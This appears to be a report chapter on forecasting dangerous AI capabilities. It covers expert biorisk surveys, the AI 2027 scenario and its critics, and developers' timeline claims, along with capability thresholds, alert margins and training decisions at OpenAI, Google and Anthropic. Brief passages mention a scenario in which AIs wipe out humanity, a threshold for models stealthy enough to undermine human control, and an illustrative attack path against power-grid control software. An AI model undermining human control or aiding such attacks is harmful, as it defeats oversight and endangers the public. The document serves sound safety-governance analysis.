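The Forecasting Research Institute had used these methods on a much larger question around the start of 2025. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports its survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. The participants estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about what AI models could do and several about safeguards.

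| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

An increase from 0.3% to 1.5% a year means going from about one chance in 333 to one in 67. The safeguards in the last row would remove about nine-tenths of the increase from the influenza scenario. They include protection against jailbreaks, a ban on releasing the weights of frontier models, and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. A developer can implement only some of these safeguards by itself.

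The troubleshooting test, called the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants thought AI would not match the best of five virologist teams on the test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, then tested OpenAI's o3. The model had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than most participants expected. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the study's abstract, reports the same result.

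Experts sometimes overestimate AI, as they did in the Active Site trial. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks and the necessary materials to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. Half of them could use AI models as well as the internet.

| | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
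| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five people without AI and four with it, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, though it is very unlikely to have missed the large one that most forecasters expected. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner.

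Forecasters therefore underestimated AI's performance on a written test and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. Both mistakes matter equally to a developer. A threshold based on the written test would have triggered safeguards in 2025, when the trial found no measurable help with the practical work. Adopting safeguards that early may still be right, because later models could be far more useful and DNA screening takes years to arrange. The forecasters, however, expected slow change, predicting that 7% of novices using AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

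Together, the two surveys also cast doubt on the 1.5% estimate. By the time of the second survey, AI had already met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to that level. Yet the new panel's median for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the trial. The comparison is rough because the panels were different and the second used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. But it suggests that people may raise their risk estimates much more when asked to imagine an AI capability than when AI actually achieves it.

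### Google DeepMind's forecasts from 2024

Google DeepMind's 2024 paper on dangerous capability evaluations also used professional forecasters. The company had tested its Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (another term for autonomous replication) and reasoning about themselves, and found no strong dangerous abilities. The forecasters' median dates for later models to reach high scores ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the ability.

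The cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra in 2026 fit the early part of that range, though this check is only approximate because the forecasters were considering different tests. Persuasion and self-reasoning are harder to judge, because a high score on the paper's own tests would not show up as a public event. Still, the forecasts look better than the virology ones, and their practical implication for the company in 2024 was that it should have cyber safeguards ready within a few years.

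### How "AI 2027" was built

A scenario can help a developer see what the world will look like when a capability arrives and which decision will come first, which a probability doesn't show. The best-known example is "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through.

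Kokotajlo had published a similar scenario in 2021, a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the following years. OpenAI hired him a year after the post. After leaving in 2024, he founded the AI Futures Project and recruited Lifland, a superforecaster. The team extended trends in computing power and AI ability, ran war games in which people played the main actors, and asked outside experts for comments. It then wrote a story in which AI agents take over programming and then AI research during 2027, with each generation building a more capable one. In one ending, the AIs wipe out humanity by 2030.

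A detailed story is less likely than it feels. If it has six main steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has a 26% chance of happening. AI 2027 came from forecasters who knew this and whose own medians at publication were 2028 or later. Many readers nevertheless took its title as a prediction.

To build its AI scenarios, CFG, a European think tank, first listed 25 factors that could shape the technology's course, then used them to construct several futures. This follows the practice of climate scientists and the oil company Shell. A single story, by contrast, can follow cause and effect more closely, and readers can compare it with events month by month.

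### What critics said about the model

A timeline model supported the story. It started from METR's time horizons and estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder". In one version, progress was superexponential, meaning each doubling of the time horizon took less time than the one before.

Assuming that each doubling takes less time than the last largely determines the forecast. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase, then take about 39 months, compared with 60 if every doubling took six months. Twenty take about 53 months instead of 120. The total never exceeds 60 months, however many doublings there are, so the curve reaches infinity after five years.

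The most detailed criticism came from titotal (2025), a computational physicist, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. titotal challenged, one by one, the assumptions in the model's roughly 300 lines of code. A main target was the superexponential curve. METR had found that a plain exponential fitted its data much better than a curve that reaches infinity. Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication and released an improved model, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

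Forecasters within the project also disagreed. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures forecasters predicted.

*The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of the criticism. Its author also found the curve suspicious, and gave it roughly zero probability when trying out the code. But the essay defends using flawed models because people still have to make decisions, and the alternative is often an unstated guess. That defence is fair as long as readers treat the dates as rough. Publishing a model at least lets other people, such as a physicist working in their spare time, find the weak assumption, which they can't do with an unstated guess.

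### How the dates moved

The authors' forecast dates moved later, then much earlier. Lifland's median forecast for AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. The press reported the delay in January 2026, and HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), following *The Guardian*, gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says this coverage contained substantial errors.

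Later updates used two other milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
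| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change partly to new data showing that time horizons were doubling faster. But Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that judgement brings the forecast date forward by about six months. A good part of the quantitative model's output therefore reflects expert opinion.

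In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways of estimating when one will arrive, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. Their forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

Lifland and colleagues made the large change to their forecasts in November, mainly because of METR's findings. They now all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. They also kept only the simulated futures from their existing model in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and the median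 date in those was February 2027.

That last method deserves some caution because the new date depends on unusual cases in a model that had just given a low probability to what happened. Fewer than 4% of the futures simulated with Kokotajlo's settings had reached such a speed-up. Lifland and colleagues looked into why but could not reach a firm conclusion.

Tadepalli accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but thinks the forecasters inferred too much from it. METR's evidence concerns research inside one AI company, so it doesn't show that an AI that excels at that research will soon outdo experts in every other field, where collecting data may be slow. People who expected a bottleneck between the two have no new reason to change their minds. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and suspects that many people were making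 updates they should have made months earlier.

The accuracy of the original "AI 2027" scenario depends on the measure. In April 2026, AI Futures Project judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Lifland and colleagues estimate that by November the speed-up of AI research was five months ahead of it. But Naam calculates that the real research tasks AI can finish are less than a hundredth as long as those in the scenario. A developer using the scenario to plan would do better to follow a few of these measures separately than to ask whether the scenario as a whole is on track.

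### Developers' own forecasts

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone for hours, days or even weeks. As of early December 2026, that period is under way. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about a working week fits the description of working alone, but none of the six models that Hong tested on real work met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Anthropic did not say how to judge whether a system matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, so people may still disagree about the forecast after the period ends.

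In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of having an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to HotNews.ro, he added that the company might completely fail to reach the second goal. The first date has passed. OpenAI's figures for October show agents completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. People could disagree about whether that performance is good enough for a research intern, and the announcement included no test for deciding. Altman also gave no probabilities, so neither goal can be scored with the Brier rule.

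In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark made a forecast that is easier to check. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he thought it at least 60% likely that, before 2029, an AI model would handle the whole training of the model that replaces it. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he means a system that trains a more powerful one with no human involved, and that he puts the chance of this by 2027 at 30%. Clark did not expect it in 2026, but thought a demonstration with a smaller model might come within a year or two.

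If it happens by the end of 2028, his forecast of 60% will score 0.16, and if it doesn't, 0.36. People could still disagree about whether it happened. A company might let AI do all the research and engineering while a person approves the budget, and someone would have to decide whether that person counts as involved.

### Whether to trust a company's forecast

A developer has something to gain from predicting rapid progress, because investors will pay more for a company that seems close to automating research, and lawmakers may write rules around the future it describes. Anthropic gave its forecast for 2026 or 2027 in a policy submission, where it also asked for tighter export controls on chips and much more electricity for AI.

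Companies can also have an incentive to forecast later dates. Under a safety framework, predicting that a dangerous capability is near may commit a company to expensive safeguards or a delay. A company could therefore predict faster progress to investors than in its safety documents. Comparing the two can reveal this. Outside forecasters have interests too. The AI Futures Project has no AI models to sell, but it uses its forecasts of early dates to argue for a pause.

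The main argument for listening to developers is that they have data nobody else has, including results from unreleased models. The past year gives this argument some support. In April 2026, AI Futures Project noted that some company researchers it respected expected automated AI research sooner than it did. It gave their view limited weight because many other researchers expected automation later. Seven months later, its own forecast had moved a long way towards those company researchers' view.

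However, it changed its mind because of evidence from inside Anthropic that outsiders can't fully examine. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its public report, and calls this irresponsible for a company predicting such rapid change. OpenAI and Google have published more detailed figures on their agents' work. Outsiders have good reason to take a forecast based on private data seriously, but it is harder for them to check.

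Scoring forecasts could settle some of this over time, because a company that exaggerates to raise money will build up a poor record. Each forecast has to include a date, a probability and a resolution rule, and someone outside the company has to judge the outcome. Active Site showed that this is practical by letting an outside institute collect predictions before its trial had finished. A developer could do the same with its next model by having staff and outsiders forecast its test results before training ends.

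## Setting capability thresholds and safety margins

Forecasting when models will become dangerous is useful only if the developer has decided what "dangerous" means. A capability threshold defines it for one kind of harm. The developer must also decide how far below the threshold to set a warning level, because it tests models only every few months, needs time to install safeguards, and may miss some of what a model can do.

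### From a threat model to a threshold

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) described how it planned to derive thresholds for misuse. Staff and outside experts would write threat models and work out which new abilities in a model would raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They would then look for measurable signs that a model has those abilities or soon will.

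A developer can choose the abilities by following Google's rule, described earlier, of taking the smallest set that completes a path to severe harm. In the power grid example, the attackers have to enter the power company's office network, cross into the network that runs the grid, find an unknown flaw in the control software, turn it into a working attack, and strike when engineers can't quickly restore power. If the attackers can already do everything except find the flaw and build the attack, those two abilities are the smallest set.

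A threshold is too high if it includes abilities that the group doesn't need from the model. For example, if the threshold also required writing convincing phishing emails, a model that could find and exploit flaws but not write the emails would count as safe, even though the group can write its own. A threshold is too low if it leaves out a necessary ability. Many flaws are very hard to exploit, so a model that could only find them might trigger expensive safeguards without giving the group a usable attack.

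Most harms can be caused in more than one way, so the threshold has to be based on the easiest. If the group could also get in through a contractor's badly written software, a threshold based on the control software would be reached too late. In October 2024, version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required staff to make a compelling case that they had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models, and that no untested threat carried substantial risk. Staff can support the claim about untested threats with expert opinion but can't prove it.

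The developer then has to word the threshold so that a test can show whether a model has reached it. "Finds serious flaws in control software" is too vague. A testable version might require the model, with standard tools and no human help, to succeed on half of a set of tasks that each take a skilled person 160 hours to find and exploit a flaw. That is about a month of full-time work, which may be more expert time than the group can get.

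Anthropic's 2023 policy set a precise threshold for early signs that a model could replicate by itself. It listed five sample tasks that would each take an expert roughly two to eight hours, such as writing a worm that spreads to undefended machines on a small network. The model had ten attempts at each task, with a budget of about $1,000 per attempt. One success counted as a pass, because Anthropic expected that a model succeeding one time in ten could easily improve. A model that passed half the tasks met the threshold.

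The scoring rule matters as much as the tasks. If attempts are independent and the tasks equally hard, a model with a 7% chance of success per attempt will pass about half the tasks under this rule. With one attempt at each, it would pass about one in fourteen.

### Biological thresholds at three developers

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all define thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, so these thresholds are the easiest to compare. The table draws on OpenAI's framework (April 2025), version 3.1 of Google's framework (April 2026) and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026). Google's levels also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

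| Developer and level | Who the model helps | What it makes possible | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic technical training | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | An expert develops a highly dangerous new threat, or the model and its equipment make a biological threat without human help | None given |
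| Google, Tracked | People with low to medium resources | A material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm | A world without generative AI |
| Google, Critical | People with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining, and using, weapons that could well cause catastrophic damage | None given |
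| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Designing and using a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19, without a world-leading specialist | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

Google introduced Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026. Until then it had only Critical Capability Levels, so a model could help someone carry out a serious attack and still be below every threshold. One Tracked level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. Google has no Tracked level for cyberattacks, but it may add more levels.

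The companies use similar names for different capability thresholds. Google's Critical level concerns people with low to medium resources, so it is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical. A reader who learned that a Google model was below Critical and an OpenAI model was above High could easily conclude that the OpenAI model was more dangerous, when the companies might just have set their thresholds at different levels.

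The definitions also differ in how directly a test can show whether a model meets them. Google defines its levels by harm, so its staff have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how many would succeed and how many victims there would be. Harm is closer to what matters, but estimating it takes a lot of judgement. OpenAI's High level can be tested more directly, because researchers could compare novices who have the model with novices who have only the tools available in 2021. The Active Site trial made a similar comparison and found no measurable benefit from AI. But OpenAI requires "meaningful" assistance without giving a number, so even a trial that found a benefit might not show that a model had reached the High level.

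A fixed baseline prevents a gradual increase from going unnoticed. If each new model makes a novice 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the previous model did, the novice is about five times as likely to succeed after four generations, even though no single release looked alarming compared with its predecessor.

Anthropic's higher threshold has changed along with its threat model. In May 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined it as the ability to substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. By July 2026, it concerned help to a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Without that help, such a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. Anthropic says it focused on teams that attackers could realistically assemble.

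Cyber thresholds are harder to compare. OpenAI has a High and a Critical level, Google has only a Critical level, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has none. Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 policies listed cyber operations as a capability to keep assessing. Anthropic still restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. A developer can therefore act without a threshold, but outsiders then can't check its decision against a published threshold.

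### Alert thresholds

An alert threshold is a level set below a capability threshold. Reaching it signals that the capability threshold may be reached before the next full assessment. The alert threshold works like a car's fuel light, which comes on while there is still enough fuel to reach a petrol station. How early the light should come on depends on how far apart the stations are and how accurate the gauge is.

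Google sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than its Critical levels, using test results, expert assessments and other information. A model that reaches an alert threshold may pose no new danger yet, but time to prepare is running out. A model at a Tracked level, by contrast, already poses a significant danger and needs proportionate safeguards.

When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google's staff examine how close it is to the Critical level and prepare a response. If they decide that the model is still far from that level and its risks are acceptable, they may move the alert threshold. This makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy. But a company under commercial pressure could move the threshold every time a model crossed it, and Google's framework gives no figures that would let outsiders see how wide the margin is or whether it has shrunk.

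OpenAI has a similar arrangement for AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High level when its effect, relative to a 2024 baseline, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. By then, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safeguards it will need at the Critical level. Anthropic has no general system of alert thresholds in version 3.4, though it thinks earlier or more easily measured thresholds might make sense for automated research.

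### How wide the margin should be

A simple formula shows what the safety margin has to cover:

alert level = threshold / (u × 2^((T+S)/d))

- T is the time between assessments.
- S is the time needed to install safeguards.
- d is the doubling time of the ability, which forecasters estimate from trends in past models.
- u is the factor by which tests understate the ability.

For the power grid, suppose the threshold is 160 hours, assessments are three months apart, safeguards take three months to install, and models can do tasks 1.5 times as long as tests suggest. These figures are illustrative, and no developer has adopted them.

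| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Alert level |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 2.8 times | About 38 hours |
| Two months | 8 times | About 13 hours |

If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, a model that scores just under 38 hours does not trigger the alarm, although its true level is about 57 hours. At the next assessment, three months later, the developer's best model can do tasks of about 95 hours and scores about 63 hours, which triggers the alarm. Models reach 160 hours three months after that, just as the safeguards are ready.

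If the developer assumes a doubling time of four months and the real one is two, the same alert comes much too late. A model scoring just under 38 hours again fails to trigger it, but the best model will have reached 160 hours by the next assessment. The safeguards will be ready three months later, when models can do tasks of about 450 hours. Google's "marginally earlier" alert may therefore be too close to the threshold, since the two alert levels in the table are about a quarter and a twelfth of it.

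A developer can narrow the margin by building safeguards in advance. If the safeguards are ready when the alarm goes off, S is zero and the alert level for a four-month doubling time rises from 38 hours to about 63. Pausing development while staff install the safeguards has much the same effect because the developer's models stop improving in the meantime, though a pause doesn't stop other companies' models from improving.

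The number u is hard to estimate because nobody knows a model's full ability. Google warns that others may put much more effort into elicitation than it does when assessing risk, so it tries to test models with the tools and extra computing time that later systems will probably use. A model can also become more capable after a test as people find better ways to use it. In 2024, Anthropic allowed for the possibility that someone might steal or modify a model in the following months and push it over a threshold, but admitted that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

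The formula also assumes steady growth, but Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend for cyber abilities. To cover a jump of that size, the developer would add seven months to T and S, which lowers the alert level for a four-month doubling time to about 11 hours. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon on METR's software tasks is already about a working week, so it would be past this alert level if the threshold applied to ordinary software work. A margin wide enough to cover every surprise may therefore mean the developer should start on the safeguards immediately.

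### The history of Anthropic's margin

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included a numerical margin. Anthropic planned to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and to design the tests to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level of concern. For example, if models reach that level at 600 units of effective compute, the warning threshold is 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger the warning, and the next test would come at 396, when effective compute could still grow about 1.5 times before reaching 600. Anthropic wanted this remaining margin so that training could continue safely during the evaluation. The margin didn't have to cover the time needed to install safeguards, because Anthropic had promised to pause training if the required ones weren't ready.

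The policy also required tests every three months, because fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model without more training compute. Before each training run, staff would forecast the new model's capabilities, including how likely it was to reach the next safety level. These forecasts would inform the executives and the board but did not commit the company to anything.

Anthropic found the sixfold margin hard to apply. To know whether a test's warning threshold is in the right place, staff have to predict how a model with six times the effective compute will perform on dangerous tasks. Even the fine-tuning study described earlier predicted new abilities only up to a fourfold increase in compute.

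Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of changes to the policy. In an October 2024 entry, it admitted that staff had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. Staff could not confidently predict the margin with the techniques they had, so they had relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

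The same review found that the most recent tests had finished three days late, and that some had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The weak elicitation was probably the more serious problem, because it can increase u a great deal, while a three-day delay hardly changes T. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had substantially understated the models' abilities.

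In version 2 of the policy, which took effect that month, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure. It kept the fourfold trigger for testing but extended the three-month interval to six months of accumulated improvements. It explained that the three-month schedule had led teams to run frequent tests when they could have been developing better ones.

The formula gives a rough idea of whether that was a good trade, assuming safeguards take three months to install. With a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's first estimate, better tests could make up for the longer interval by cutting u from 1.5 to about 1.1. If the doubling time were four months, the alert level would fall from 38 hours to about 34 even with perfect tests. The longer interval was therefore easier to defend in 2024 than it would be at the current pace of progress.

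Version 2 replaced the numerical margin with a forecasting step. Anthropic asked staff to informally forecast how much further training and elicitation would improve test results before the next full round of testing. In effect, staff were estimating the same quantities as in the formula, but without having to reach a particular number. Anthropic hoped to improve the forecasts until it could rely on them for judgements about risk.

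The policy also required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless staff could show that it was far enough below. If a model was only just far enough below, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, could require further testing before the usual fourfold increase. Anthropic kept all of these rules in its May 2025 version.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on the tests that will show whether models have passed a threshold, or on the safeguards the models will need. The policy describes what a developer should be able to argue convincingly at each threshold, instead of listing tests and controls in advance. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

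This was partly a return to Anthropic's original view, in 2023, that definitions of all future safety levels written at once would almost certainly become outdated. It had therefore promised to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below, but it dropped that promise in March 2025. Now it has only a schedule, which requires a risk report every three to six months and an earlier analysis of some models that pose significantly greater risks. The schedule limits how long a danger can go unreported, but doesn't set how close to a threshold a model may come before Anthropic acts.

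Anthropic had good reason to drop a number that it could not measure. But engineers often use rough safety factors to deal with uncertainty, and with a rough margin, someone at least has to decide what to do when a model enters it. An informal forecast can be more accurate, but it is easier to adjust to suit the decision a company already wants to make.

### The objection that thresholds come too late

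*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is too high, so even a well-placed warning wouldn't help. The Critical level has two indicators. The leading indicator, meant to give early notice, is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator depends on progress that has already happened. A model meets it by producing a generational improvement, such as that from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

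If "several months" means six, the company will have made progress equal to 30 months at the 2024 rate before the indicator is met. The critic estimates roughly three years and thinks even that is charitable, since a fivefold speedup may well grow to tenfold or twentyfold. The critic argues that the leading indicator hardly helps, because by the time it is met the model already does research better than the best people. Anthropic's own threshold for automated research uses a doubling of the rate of progress, and six months at that speed would bring only 12 months' worth of progress.

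The critic also objects that nobody can measure OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI gives an example of a generational improvement but no method for deciding when two improvements are equivalent. Epoch AI's estimate of progress in training algorithms has a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, and progress after the main training run is even harder to measure. The critic suggests that a fivefold speed-up might already be within the measurement error.

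This is a good reason to define the terms, but it weakens the case for a lower threshold. If the ends of the interval differ by a factor of about three, a twofold speed-up is much easier to miss than a fivefold one. A lower threshold gives an earlier warning only if the developer can tell when a model has reached it.

The critic proposes a much more specific replacement, which is to halt development when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, with an independent body making the decision. A good researcher working without AI needs roughly two months to write a paper that a leading machine learning conference will accept. When the essay appeared, the critic estimated that developers had about two years to prepare. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach two months in about 11 months, or around October 2027. However,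 METR already struggles to measure the longest horizons, and would need tasks several times longer to measure a two-month horizon.

The call for independent judgement is easier to support. Outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but the critic found no mention of an outside evaluator for self-improvement in OpenAI's published account of the model. OpenAI therefore decides for itself whether it has reached a threshold that would require it to halt its most valuable work. Another critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, worries more about the cyber thresholds, partly because only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misaligned models.

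### The case for lagging indicators

One clear advantage of lagging indicators is that they depend on what models have actually done. A model can do very well on research benchmarks and still fail at ordinary research tasks, as the gap between time horizons and OpenAI's internal figures suggests. A company that halted work whenever a benchmark score looked alarming might stop several times unnecessarily, and its staff might then take the next alarm less seriously.

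This kind of evidence works better for self-improvement than for most other risks. Google normally assumes that outsiders may get more out of a model than its own testers can. But it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it may use its own speed of progress to judge whether its models have reached its research thresholds. In the formula, u should be close to 1, because the company is already trying as hard as it can to make the model useful.

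For biological weapons, a lagging indicator would be an attack, so the developer has to rely on earlier and less certain evidence. Automated research, by contrast, can speed up for some time before anyone is harmed, although that time may be short. A developer could keep the fivefold indicator as a backstop and add an earlier one, such as a twofold speed-up lasting two months. The earlier indicator would trigger only preparations and an outside review, so a false alarm would be much less disruptive than a halt.

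### Thresholds that can change

A developer may need to change even a precise threshold if it is in the wrong place. Anthropic's 2023 policy specified the tasks, the number of attempts and the pass mark for its replication threshold. A year later, Anthropic decided that models at that level did not need the stronger safeguards, and made the threshold a checkpoint that would lead to more tests and faster preparation. Keeping the original threshold would have made Anthropic spend money and staff time on a danger it no longer considered serious.

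Companies often have the strongest motive to revise a threshold when their models are about to reach it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework after Astra neared the Critical cyber level. OpenAI was adding safeguards at the time, and in September it designated Astra as Critical under the existing definition, so the rewrite won't necessarily loosen the thresholds. But outsiders will find it hard to tell whether any change reflects new evidence or a wish to continue development.

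A developer could reduce this suspicion by applying the old threshold to models already in training and reporting their results against both the old and new thresholds. Anthropic partly addresses it by requiring board approval for changes and publishing each new version with a record of what is different. Outsiders can therefore see when a threshold has moved, though they can't prevent it.

### A shared threshold

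In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on common thresholds. Its *People must remain in control of the future* suggests basing them on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss used in scaling laws and e is about 2.718. A loss of 2.50 gives a perplexity of about 12, which is the same uncertainty as a choice among 12 equally likely next tokens. A loss of 2.11 gives a perplexity of about 8.

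Developers can predict loss long before a training run ends, so they could often tell in advance whether a new model would cross a perplexity threshold. That would make the safety margin easier to set than for hacking or biology. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic similarly planned to track effective compute through measures such as a model's loss on test text.

But the Greek site InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculated its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

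Like any measure of average loss, perplexity also does not indicate whether a model could cause a particular harm. Developers could use a common threshold to decide when to examine a model more closely, but they would still need threat models to decide what to look for.

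## How forecasts enter decisions on training and release

A developer can act on a forecast at five main points: when it sets research priorities, plans a model's training run, checks the model during training, lets its own staff use it, and releases it to customers. Forecasts matter most at the beginning, when there is no model to test. By release, the developer relies mostly on test results and uses forecasts mainly to judge what people will later learn to do with the model.

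In the power grid example, suppose a company expects its next model to be able to find and exploit flaws in the control software. A year ahead, it can assign engineers to build filters that block requests for help with such attacks. When it plans the training run, it can postpone the start, make the model smaller, or first better protect the model's weights (its parameters, which a thief could copy). During training, it can test saved versions more often. Once the model is finished, the company can limit which employees use it, and later offer it only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

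The companies' written rules require much less than this.

| Decision | Google's framework, April 2026 | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research priorities | Google may choose safeguards only once a model reaches a threshold | Public goals in a roadmap |
| Planning a training run | No specific rule | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Checks during training | Tests on some saved versions, and a response plan at an alert threshold | No fixed testing interval |
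| Internal use | Safeguards for high-risk uses of some models | A published analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk |
| Release | Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable | A published analysis if the model is significantly more capable |

Companies can do more than their rules require. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, and that it will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by January. In La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that no security incident prompted the delay.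 Anthropic therefore changed its plans because of a model that did not exist yet. It continued small-scale research in the meantime, so the delay may set it back by less than six weeks.

### Google DeepMind's process from 2023

In its 2023 statement to the UK government, Google DeepMind described a process it was exploring, in which every frontier training run would start with a forecast. Staff would compare the planned model's projected performance with that of similar models they had already assessed, add a margin for error, and assign the model to a risk category. Each category would come with recommended safeguards. For riskier models, these might include strict information security, a way to track and withdraw versions already in use, and an internal review before anyone extended the model's abilities.

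During training, staff would check that the model was not doing much better than they had predicted. Afterwards, they would apply the safeguards for the initial category by default. A team that wanted weaker safeguards would have to submit the model to an expert committee, which could change the category after reviewing tests, red-teaming and other evidence.

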